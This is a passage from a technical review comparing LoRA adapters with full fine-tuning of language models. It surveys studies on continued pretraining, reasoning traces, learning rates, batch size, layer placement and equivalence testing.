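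The test scores are therefore better evidence of lost capability than the singular values, because they show that adapters of rank 256 learned less than full fine-tuning under the training settings used, whatever the reason.

### Updating a model with recent web text

A newer study found almost no loss of capability from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn about recent events without losing older knowledge. They continued the pretraining of six models on educational web pages crawled after the models' original training data ended. They had a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens and a broader set of 40 billion, but trained adapters only on the smaller one.

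Their test, Daily Oracle, has true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a program generates from daily news. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, they tried ranks 32, 128 and 256 with several learning rates. The best averages over old and new questions were:

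| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.46 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.49 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.52 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.51 |

When Öncel and colleagues repeated full training on two other models, the scores moved by up to 0.015. Ranks 128 and 256 therefore match full fine-tuning to within that variation, while rank 32 may be slightly worse. The learning rate mattered about as much as the rank, since one rank-32 adapter with a poorly chosen learning rate and α did no better than the base model.

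In the same comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, the base model scored 0.484 on questions about events after its original training data ended, and full fine-tuning scored 0.540. Rank-128 adapters scored 0.525 and rank-256 adapters 0.534, which is 73% and 89% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The shortfall at rank 256 is well within the variation between runs. On questions about earlier events, all the models scored about the same.

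This result is encouraging for a company that wants to refresh a model and keep the update separate, but the test was easy for adapters in one respect. Full fine-tuning gained only about 0.05, and extra text did little to increase that gain. On Gemma, training on the 40-billion-token set gave the same result as training on the 6-billion-token set. Seven passes through the smaller set also gave the same result, within the variation between runs. On the two other models for which Öncel and colleagues tracked progress, scores levelled off within the first third of training. Most of the text apparently did not improve the models' answers to the test questions, so an adapter that learned slowly had time to catch up.

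### A new language

Learning a language that the base model handles badly should be more demanding. In *Racka*, Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-4B to Hungarian with 160 billion tokens, eight times as many as in the experiments on code and mathematics. Hungarian made up 44% of the text. The rest was English, German and code, included to protect the model's existing abilities.

They attached rank-64 adapters to all the linear layers, but they also replaced 32,000 of the tokens in the model's vocabulary with Hungarian ones. The new tokens needed new vectors in the embedding, the table that holds a vector for every token, so they trained the whole table as well. In total they trained 0.52 billion weights, equal to 12.5% of the base model's size, and about three quarters of these were in the embedding table.

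The model's predictions on unseen text were still improving at the end of the run, long after the adapters should have been full by any estimate of their capacity in bits. The test results were modest. On HULU, a set of Hungarian language tasks for which Csibi and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately, average accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.1%. On two other collections of Hungarian tests, the overall score barely changed and mathematical reasoning got worse.

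Csibi and colleagues did not train a fully fine-tuned version, so we don't know how much better it would have been. Their update is also only partly a LoRA adapter, because it trains the embeddings too. Biderman and colleagues regard this combination as a hybrid of LoRA and full fine-tuning, and they left it out of their own experiments. A company can still undo such an update exactly by detaching the adapter and restoring the original embedding table and vocabulary, if it has kept them.

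### Very small collections of text

Two further studies compared the methods on much less text, and neither gives a clear ranking. Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B on a German history book of about 100,000 tokens. MiCA is a variant of LoRA that trains only A and fixes B to the output directions the original weight matrix uses least. On 102 multiple-choice questions about the book, the chat model without this training scored 27.4%, LoRA 29.4%, full fine-tuning 30.4% and MiCA 39.2%.

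Random guessing would score about 25%, so LoRA and full fine-tuning had learned almost nothing from the book, and their scores differed by only one question. MiCA's lead was larger, at about ten questions, and four runs gave the same score. But a lead on so few questions about a single book is weak evidence that MiCA would also beat full fine-tuning on billions of tokens. The LoRA adapters were also on only two of the attention matrices, where they store much less than they would on the MLP layers.

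In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained two small instruction-tuned models on news articles and scientific papers, then asked the models questions about those texts. They tried ordinary next-token training and three other exercises built from the same text, such as filling in missing phrases. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning in 11 of the 16 pairs of runs and lower in the other 5, often by less than a point.

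The largest difference came from next-token training of Llama-3.2-3B on the news articles. Full fine-tuning scored 0.2, LoRA scored 37.19 and the untouched model scored 34.71. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's low score to catastrophic forgetting. With another training exercise, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA, scoring 35.47 to 28.13. The researchers ran each experiment only once. On collections this small, the training exercise and the settings seem to matter more than whether the update is an adapter.

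### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

Differences in the amount of text do not explain well why adapters fell behind in one large comparison and kept up in the other, because the adapters also differed in size. A rank-256 adapter has about 640 million parameters on Llama-2-7B and about 210 million on Gemma-3-1B. They were trained on 20 billion and 6 billion tokens respectively, or about 30 tokens per parameter in each case. Both amounts of text far exceeded the adapters' capacity in bits, yet only the adapter on Llama-2-7B fell clearly behind.

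Model size does not explain it either. In experiments on small artificial networks, *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* found that larger models need a lower rank for the same task. Llama-2-7B is the largest of the three models, so its adapters should have had the least trouble.

A better explanation is how much the base model still had to learn. The same experiments showed that a lower rank is enough when the frozen model is already close to the desired one. Öncel and colleagues used general English web text, and only 30 to 40% of the pages had addresses that the crawler had never visited. Their models had probably been trained on much of this material, or something like it, whereas code was less familiar to Llama-2-7B.

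The mathematics results complicate this. OpenWebMath is almost entirely in English, yet the gap was even wider than on code, so familiar language is evidently not enough to close it. How much the model's ability has to change may matter more. Full fine-tuning doubled the model's score on word problems, from 14.5% to 29.3%, but raised its score only slightly on the news questions, which mostly required the model to recognise the right answer.

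The age of the base model may matter for the same reason. Öncel and colleagues found that models trained on more text relative to their size tended to gain less from continued pretraining, although with only six models the pattern could be due to chance. Gemma-3-1B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight and Llama-3.2-3B on about 2,800, compared with only about 300 for Llama-2-7B. In a field that a current model already handles well, full fine-tuning may add little, so using an adapter instead would lose little.

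The learning rates also differed. On Gemma, the best rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, whereas the adapters trained on code had no such increase. To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the task, someone would have to train a current model both ways on tens of billions of tokens from an unfamiliar field and search for the best rate for each method. No comparison of the two methods on more than 10 billion tokens seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Öncel and colleagues used their 40 billion tokens only for full fine-tuning, and Csibi and colleagues used their 160 billion only for an adapter.

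A company that updates a current model with a few billion tokens of recent web text can probably use an adapter of rank 128 or more with little loss in capability. For a large body of text in a field the model knows poorly, the results on Llama-2-7B are still the best guide, and they suggest that even an adapter of rank 256 could lose more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

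## Does instruction tuning need more than an adapter?

In Biderman and colleagues' instruction-tuning runs, rank-256 adapters closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning. Lower ranks, which engineers use more often, sometimes did worse.

### Code, mathematics and chat

Adapter rank made a large difference on code. After four passes through the programming examples, adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 solved 35.8%, 41.7% and 49.8% of the HumanEval problems. Full fine-tuning solved 47.0% after four passes and peaked at 49.7% after eight. The rank-256 adapter therefore matched full fine-tuning's best result, while the rank-16 adapter solved about 23 fewer of the 164 problems.

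The tie at rank 256 depends partly on how Biderman and colleagues sampled answers from the models. The scores above come from a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most likely tokens. At a higher temperature, after four passes, the fully fine-tuned model solved more problems on the first attempt than the rank-256 adapter did. The difference shrank with more attempts at each problem.

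On mathematics, the adapters mainly needed more training. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K word problems solved after different numbers of passes through the training data.

| Method | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44.7 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 55.7 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
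| Full fine-tuning | 60.4 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 59.9 |

The best rank-256 score is 0.8 points below the best score from full fine-tuning, a difference of about 11 problems out of 1,319 that could easily be due to chance. But full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two passes, while the adapter took eight to reach 63.4%. The base model scored 14.5%, and rank 256 achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that score, compared with 88% for rank 16.

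All four scores were lower after 16 passes through the examples than after 8, so an adapter that is still behind can't always catch up with more passes.

To test adapters on general assistants rather than specialists, Biderman and colleagues also trained models on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 conversations, math and science problems, code and other tasks. GPT-4 graded the models on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The base model scored 2.74, full fine-tuning reached 5.86, and even the rank-16 adapter reached 6.00. All the differences between methods were within the margin of error. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best scores of the four methods were all between 50.2% and 50.9%. Rank 16 fell behind only on GSM8K, where its best score was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning and 33.5% for rank 256. The adapters again learned more slowly,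 scoring best after about four passes through the data, compared with two for full fine-tuning.

An earlier test on the same collection had the opposite result. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hamish Ivison and others in which QLoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a base model whose weights have been compressed to a lower precision, and the compression may explain some of the gap.

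### One learning curve for all ranks

Thinking Machines looked for a general relationship between adapter size and the amount of data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The datasets were Tulu3, for instruction following, and a subset of OpenThoughts3, for reasoning. Each run made a single pass through the data, and they measured log loss instead of test scores.

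The plotted line for each rank shows the lowest loss that any run had reached at each step, with every run repeated at several learning rates. This compares the methods fairly at their best, but an engineer who has to choose one learning rate in advance will usually get a loss a little above the line.

With full fine-tuning and with high-rank adapters, the loss followed almost the same curve, falling by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank adapters fell behind this curve in order of rank, starting with the lowest. Their loss then kept falling, but more slowly.

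A low-rank adapter therefore needs more training examples, and the shape of the curve shows roughly how many. If each doubling of the steps lowers the loss by δ and an adapter's loss is behind by g, a model on the common curve would need 2^(g/δ) times as many steps to catch up. If g is half of δ, that is about 41% more steps. A low-rank adapter that has left the curve would need more than this because it learns more slowly.

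The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, fit this pattern less well. With this model, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which Thinking Machines suggests may be random variation. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used training software, has published a guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments. The guide recommends rank 256 for supervised training but includes results only for reinforcement learning.

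### Why loss and test scores can disagree

Log loss measures how well a model predicts a reference answer, one token at a time. For an answer of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | question and the correct tokens before t)

When loss is measured, the model is always given the correct text so far, even if it would have generated something else. In a benchmark, it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a solution takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will finish without an error in 37% of cases. At 99.88% per step, that falls to 30%. A difference that hardly shows in the average loss can lower the score on a test of long reasoning by several points.

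A model's loss can improve without its benchmark scores rising. Most tokens in an answer are matters of wording, and a model can predict the wording slightly better without solving more problems. Benchmarks with few questions also miss small differences that show up in the loss.

In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) measured both. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 to 30,000 examples to write clinical notes at Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each note on five pass-or-fail criteria, for a score from 0 to 5.

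With 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1 to 64 all scored about 1.7 to 1.8. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 scored lower than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. In a separate run with 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the loss by about 0.009 nats, with no sudden improvement at any rank. The gains above rank 8 were evidently too small to change the scores.

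In the 1,000-example test, methods with lower loss tended to score better, but the correlation across the seven methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With so few methods, and such small differences between them, this comparison was unlikely to show whether loss and score are related.

The Baseten result covers one highly repetitive kind of document, and an AI model did all the grading. It is also unclear whether the rank-1 and rank-4 adapters reached their capacity. Kirkby and O'Neill say a note is about 1,000 tokens long, so the full set would contain roughly 30 million bits, more than a rank-4 adapter should hold. Elsewhere they count only about 200 tokens per example, which would leave a rank-4 adapter with unused capacity. They report the same patterns on customer datasets of 100,000 to more than a million examples, for which they often use ranks 16 to 64, but they have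 not published those results.

### Learning from long reasoning traces

The hardest supervised task for an adapter is probably learning to reason at length. Developers train a smaller model on reasoning traces, the step-by-step reasoning that a strong model generates before its answer. The full OpenThoughts3 dataset has 1.2 million such traces on mathematics, code and science, generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Many are thousands of tokens long, so this kind of instruction tuning can involve as much text as continued pretraining.

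In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm trained on the whole dataset five times. They want to run reasoning models on phones, where a detachable adapter would let one model switch between quick answers and long reasoning. The table gives their scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions.

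| Test | Before training | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10 | 47 | 56 | 61 |
| AIME 2025 | 17 | 39 | 38 | 54 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36 | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 43 | 47 |

How far the adapter appears to fall short of full fine-tuning depends heavily on the test. On MATH-500, a rank-128 adapter gained 17 points and full fine-tuning gained 19. The gains were 18 and 30 points on LiveCodeBench, and 21 and 37 on AIME 2025. Testing on MATH-500 alone would make the adapter look almost as good as full fine-tuning.

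The adapter did far worse on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Full fine-tuning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 9% to 51%, but a rank-128 adapter reached only 18%. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that capacity or the details of training matter more in small models. Capacity seems the less likely explanation, because the 3B model's adapter has about three quarters as many parameters as the 7B model's, and the 7B model learned well. The adapters were also trained with smaller batches than full fine-tuning and only 2.5 times its learning rate, whereas Thinking Machines found that ten times worked best.

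But a higher learning rate might not have closed the gap. In *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces, with adapters of rank 64 and 256. They tried ordinary LoRA, LoRA at ten times the learning rate, and their own method, which increases the scaling constant α instead. Their method came closest to full fine-tuning, but none of the three surpassed it. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which they think requires a large capacity to learn.

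Adapters have less trouble when the model can already reason. *AdaMame* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on reasoning traces. On a multilingual mathematics test, LoRA scored 60.6% and full fine-tuning 59.2%, with a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. The adapter had to adjust an existing skill, which presumably takes a smaller change than learning the skill from scratch.

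### Where the 13% shortfall comes from

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA lags full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale supervised training. The figure comes from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), where it describes a single adapter of rank 32. *SRPO* omits this detail, which makes the figure look like a general gap between adapters and full fine-tuning.

In that experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3. Full fine-tuning scored 60% on AIME 2024, and the rank-32 adapter trailed it by 13%. The adapter scored about 47% if this means percentage points, or about 52% if it means 13% of the full fine-tuning score. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the adapter solved between two and four fewer than full fine-tuning.

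The adapter was very small for the task. Thinking Machines reports that this training took 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which implies about 8 billion tokens at the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. A rank-32 adapter on a model of this size has roughly 90 million parameters, which can store perhaps 180 million bits. The company also says it used a high batch size, which its earlier experiments had found to put LoRA at a disadvantage. The 13% therefore combines the effects of a low rank, a very large dataset and a high batch size, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

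The shortfall then shrank to 6% when Thinking Machines continued with a different kind of training. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answers, and a stronger model (the teacher) scores every token. The score for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where each p is the probability that the model in question gave to that token. The student learns to avoid tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. After about 150 steps of this, the fully fine-tuned model had risen from 60% to 70%.

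In *SRPO*, Liu and colleagues suggest that adapters benefit because the student gets feedback on every token. This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary supervised training also gives feedback on every token. A more likely reason is that the student trains on text it generates itself. If the adapter had left it slightly more prone to early mistakes, supervised training on perfect traces would not show it how to recover, but on-policy training would. The two students also imitated the same teacher, which would tend to bring their scores closer together.

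Liu and colleagues found an even smaller gap with their own method, in which the model acts as its own teacher after reading notes on its earlier mistakes. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one problem. But they started from a model already trained on 400,000 reasoning prompts. The adapter apparently had to learn only the final stage, so the result is little evidence of whether it could have learned from the traces.

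Thinking Machines has since updated its instructions for a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. According to the company's *Distillation*, the model trained with a rank-128 adapter scores about 65% on AIME 2024 after supervised training on traces and about 76.7% after on-policy distillation. Training only an adapter in both stages can therefore produce a high score. The company gives no score for full fine-tuning, so any remaining gap between the two methods is unknown.

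### Reasoning without written steps

A comparison in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, October 2026) tested a different kind of reasoning by training Qwen3-0.6B to name the next step of a logical proof without writing anything down first. A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Training began with a lookahead of up to 8 and moved to harder problems each time the model got 98% of recent examples right.

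Full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 8 and 64 all reached a lookahead of 128. The rank-8 adapter took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning, and the rank-64 adapter took 1.13 times as many. Each step takes less computation with LoRA because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. By the researchers' count, the rank-8 adapter used 0.95 times as much total computation as full fine-tuning, and the rank-64 adapter used 0.85 times as much.

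The timing does not suggest that the adapters were running out of capacity. The rank-8 adapter needed 2.6 times as many steps as full fine-tuning at a lookahead of 32, but the gap narrowed as the problems got harder. A low learning rate may explain the slow start, since all three runs used settings chosen for full fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues ran each method only once, so the ratios are approximate. They also stopped this comparison at 128. Full fine-tuning reached 256 in their other experiments, and an adapter might have stalled between 128 and 256. The extra steps matter little here because a program generates unlimited new problems, but needing 56% more examples would be a serious drawback if experts had to write them.

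### Where adapters can be expected to match full fine-tuning

The evidence that adapters match full fine-tuning is strongest for general chat and instruction-following. On a mixture of about 326,000 examples, rank 16 was enough for conversation and general knowledge, and rank 256 was enough for mathematics too. Loss curves from Thinking Machines support this on newer models. Rank 8 was enough for up to 30,000 examples of repetitive business documents, though only one published study shows this.

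For specialised skills taught with about 100 million tokens, the evidence that adapters match full fine-tuning is strong only at higher ranks. Rank 64 came close in mathematics, but code needed rank 256. Adapters are also likely to need more passes through the data than full fine-tuning.

Adapters have not been shown to match full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of long reasoning traces, which can total billions of tokens. On such data, adapters of rank 32 to 128 improved the model noticeably less than full fine-tuning did, especially on the hardest tests, and even rank 256 did not surpass full fine-tuning. A company that wants to teach a model to reason from such data and still keep the update separate should probably use a high rank and follow the supervised stage with on-policy training.

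## How much of the measured gap comes from badly chosen training settings?

Using the same training settings for an adapter and for full fine-tuning favours whichever method the settings suit, even though the two runs then differ only in the method. Biderman and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods in their long runs on code, and the Qualcomm researchers trained their adapters at a learning rate only 2.5 times that of full fine-tuning. The adapters fell behind in both cases, and the settings may explain some of the gap.

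Studies of improved versions of LoRA often test too few training settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

### Finding the right learning rate

LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained 14 Llama and Qwen models with both methods at a range of rates, and estimated from a formula fitted to the results that LoRA's best rate is 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, engineers often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

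LoRA's initialization is probably part of the reason. Because B begins at zero, changes to A have little effect until B has grown, so an adapter learns slowly at first. A short run spends a larger share of its steps in this phase. Preliminary evidence from Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps.

Nobody has an adequate theory of why LoRA's best learning rate should be ten times that of full fine-tuning. Under the company's own attempt at one, the ratio would be the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32. That ratio would also change with the size of the model, but the measured ratio did not. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that the ratio depends on how the adapter is initialized and scaled. When they initialized B randomly and A to zero,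 and used a constant multiplier instead of α/r, LoRA's best learning rate was close to that of full fine-tuning on most of the models they tried.

Other researchers have measured different ratios. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33 on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Their runs were short, at roughly 80 to 310 steps for the batch sizes they used with both methods. They also lowered the learning rate during training, which lets a run start at a higher rate, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. A factor of ten is therefore a reasonable starting point for a learning-rate search, but the search is still needed.

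The best rate depends much less on the adapter's rank, because LoRA divides the adapter's output by r. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, each made from one column of B and one row of A:

(1/r)BA = (1/r)(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ)

A rank-r adapter's update is the sum of r terms, divided by r. All the terms start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each by the same amount on average, and the expected size of their mean does not depend on r. Adapters of different ranks therefore have almost identical learning curves at the start. In longer runs, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate varied by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512.

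This works only if α stays the same when the rank changes. Some engineers raise α in proportion to the rank, which cancels the division by r. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best learning rate then falls with the square root of the rank, so it halves when the rank quadruples. Their experimental results broadly match this. Someone who raises the rank and α together without changing the learning rate may wrongly conclude that a larger adapter doesn't help.

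A badly chosen learning rate can also hurt full fine-tuning. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model with 80 billion weights, they first set the learning rate for full fine-tuning 2.6 times higher than the value from their own rule. After they corrected it, full fine-tuning and adapters came within 0.003 nats of each other.

After both methods were tuned, a small difference remained. Full fine-tuning had a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' matched comparisons, which is too consistent to be chance. But the adapters achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On the customers' own tests, which mattered more to them than the loss, the adapters did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

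### Choosing which layers to adapt

An adapter can also perform worse than full fine-tuning because it is applied to the wrong layers. In the Thinking Machines experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 attention adapter performed worse than a rank-128 MLP adapter of about the same size, and adapting both kinds of layer was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. The company found the same pattern in reinforcement learning and on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights.

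Thinking Machines suggests an explanation for why attention-only adapters learned slowly even on small datasets. Training on one token has a large effect on the prediction of another when the gradients for the two tokens point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity adds up a contribution from every weight, and most of the weights are in the MLP layers. An adapter that covers those layers should therefore learn much as full fine-tuning does, at least early on, while an attention-only adapter misses most of the sum. Tan and colleagues found that attention-only adapters also store fewer bits per parameter.

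The rule may not hold for hybrid models, which combine standard attention layers with recurrent layers that keep a running summary of the text. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026, *Where Should LoRA Go?*) trained two small hybrids on school mathematics, and attention-only adapters scored highest on both. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 39.8% of the test problems with an attention-only adapter, 38.3% with an MLP-only adapter and 37.5% with an adapter on all layers.

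The test had at most 256 problems, so these differences amount to only a few problems. Borobia and colleagues also ran each experiment once, at one fixed learning rate. Adapting either the standard attention layers or the MLP layers alone had helped, but adapting both together gave 14.8%, about half the untrained model's score. They don't think the training failed, since other test scores stayed normal. But with one run at one rate, nobody can tell whether the placement was bad or the settings did not suit it.

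Putting adapters on the recurrent attention layers made little difference in a larger hybrid, Qwen3.5-4B. *Auto-Features* (2026) reports 64.54% accuracy at extracting car features from text with adapters on all layers, and 64.49% without them on the recurrent attention layers. Both versions adapted every MLP layer, so the comparison doesn't test whether adapting attention alone would have been enough.

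### The penalty for large batches

The batch size is the number of examples used to calculate each training step. Thinking Machines found that, on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased. The gap was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but it persisted at large batch sizes. Raising LoRA's rank did not reduce the gap, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause.

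The likely cause is that LoRA trains two matrices whose product changes the model. If one step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the adapter's contribution to the weights changes by

(α/r)(B·ΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA)

The gradient for each LoRA matrix is calculated with the other held fixed, so it doesn't account for the product of their changes. This product grows with the square of the step size. Large-batch runs take fewer steps over the same data and usually need larger ones, which may be why large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning has no such term because it changes W directly.

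LoRA's disadvantage at large batch sizes is real but often avoidable. LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached their best loss at small batch sizes, so a company loses quality by using LoRA only if it needs large batches, for example to finish training sooner by spreading the work over more chips.

Batch size also distorts comparisons among LoRA runs. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics and searched for the best learning rate at every batch size. Batch size still changed accuracy by more than 10 points. The best batch size depended on the amount of data but hardly on LoRA rank or model size, and the smallest batches were not always best. They did not test full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

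*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training a product of two matrices raises the loss. Ma trained small image classifiers on 5,000 images, a fifth of them deliberately mislabelled, and compared adapters with dense training of the same attention matrices. At rank 192, the adapter could make any change that dense training could, but its loss was still 0.092 nats higher. When Ma froze A at a specially chosen matrix and trained only B, the gap fell to 0.012 nats. The adapter could make the same changes either way, so most of the gap must have come from how it was trained.

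Choosing a separate learning rate for each method narrowed the gap but did not close it. A rank-128 adapter still had a higher loss than dense training in nine of ten runs, by 0.062 nats on average. When both methods used the same learning rate, however, a rank-1 adapter beat dense training by 0.4 nats, probably because it was too small to learn the wrong labels. These effects may be much larger or smaller in language models trained on clean data.

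### Four tests on one model

To find out what causes particular gaps, Fireworks AI trained Qwen3.5-9B on three artificial tasks that a program can grade, changing the data, the learning rate and the rank one at a time. The company sells both LoRA training and full fine-tuning, so it has no obvious reason to favour either, though it profits when customers run more experiments.

In the placement task, the model arranges components on a line to keep the wiring short, and breaking a single rule makes the answer invalid. Raising the LoRA adapter's rank from 32 to 128 changed the share of valid answers by only one point. Training on ten times as many different examples for the same number of steps roughly doubled that share and halved the gap with full fine-tuning. On a later test, the rank-32 adapter gave 76.33% valid answers and full fine-tuning 83.00%. Fireworks then raised the adapter's learning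 rate and tested both methods on new problems, where the adapter scored 81.67% and full fine-tuning 80.33%.

Nexa is an invented programming language, and the model has to run short programs in it and report every intermediate state. Before a search over learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 31 points on exact answers for programs of eight instructions. After the search, LoRA got 475 of 480 programs exactly right and full fine-tuning got 474. LoRA's best learning rate was 80 times that of full fine-tuning (8 × 10⁻⁵ versus 1 × 10⁻⁶), so a factor of ten would have been far too small here.

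The Nexa models had more trouble with longer programs, which used register positions (storage slots) that had not appeared in training. A higher LoRA rank did not reliably help. Training on randomly chosen positions raised the score by 34.38 points for full fine-tuning and by 3.91 points for LoRA. LoRA stayed ahead on programs of 24 instructions, scoring 89.84% against 80.47% for full fine-tuning. But Fireworks did not search again for full fine-tuning's best learning rate on the new data, so a poorly chosen rate may explain LoRA's lead.

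Rank did make a difference in register allocation, where the model must give different registers to values that are in use at the same time. Going from rank 32 to rank 128 raised the share of valid answers by eight points and removed most of the gap with full fine-tuning. Answer quality also improved. The smaller adapter seems to have lacked capacity, but Fireworks has not yet tested more data or other learning rates on this task. It also raised α in proportion to the rank, so the larger adapter might have done even better with a lower learning rate.

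Finally, Fireworks trained one model on all three tasks. When it kept the number of steps at 6,000, so that each task got about a third of its usual training, full fine-tuning did best. The table shows the average score over the three tasks.

| Method | Learning rate | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | original | 69.64 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | tuned | 75.25 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | tuned | 76.60 |
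| Full fine-tuning | original | 80.89 |

Tuning the learning rate removed half of the original 11.25-point gap, and the higher rank removed another 1.35 points. Full fine-tuning still led by 4.29 points and was ahead on all three tasks. The results come from one random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, so another run might give a different lead. Fireworks also did not tune the settings for full fine-tuning on the mixture, and doing so could widen the gap.

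When Fireworks tripled the number of steps, so that each task got its usual amount of training, full fine-tuning's lead disappeared. This suggests that the adapter was learning more slowly and had not reached the limit of what it could learn. A company with a fixed training budget would still lose quality by using the adapter.

### When does a tie show that two methods are equal?

After the training settings were tuned in the placement task, adapters and full fine-tuning differed by 0.33 points on 300 problems. The 95% confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data, ran from −4.33 to +5.00 points, and Fireworks detected no statistically significant difference. Full fine-tuning could still have been several points better or worse, so the result is not evidence that the methods are equivalent, as Fireworks notes.

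To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers first decide how large a difference would matter. They then check whether the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within that margin. If the margin is two points, an interval from −1 to +1 shows equivalence, and an interval from 3 to 5 shows a difference that matters. An interval from −4 to +5 is inconclusive because it includes differences both inside and outside the margin. Small experiments have wide intervals, so they often end in an apparent tie.

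*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, published in October 2026 by researchers led by the company Fiddler AI, describes such a test. They trained a model with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds for each method. They set the margin at two points before any run. Following Biderman and colleagues, they gave LoRA ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

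Full fine-tuning initially scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The interval for the difference was 1.17 to 2.95 points, so full fine-tuning was better, but the test could not show whether its lead exceeded the equivalence margin. The researchers then tuned each method's learning rate in the same way, trying six rates with five seeds each on separate validation data. With the chosen rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The new interval ran from a 0.75-point LoRA lead to an exact tie, well inside the margin, so the two methods were equivalent on this task.

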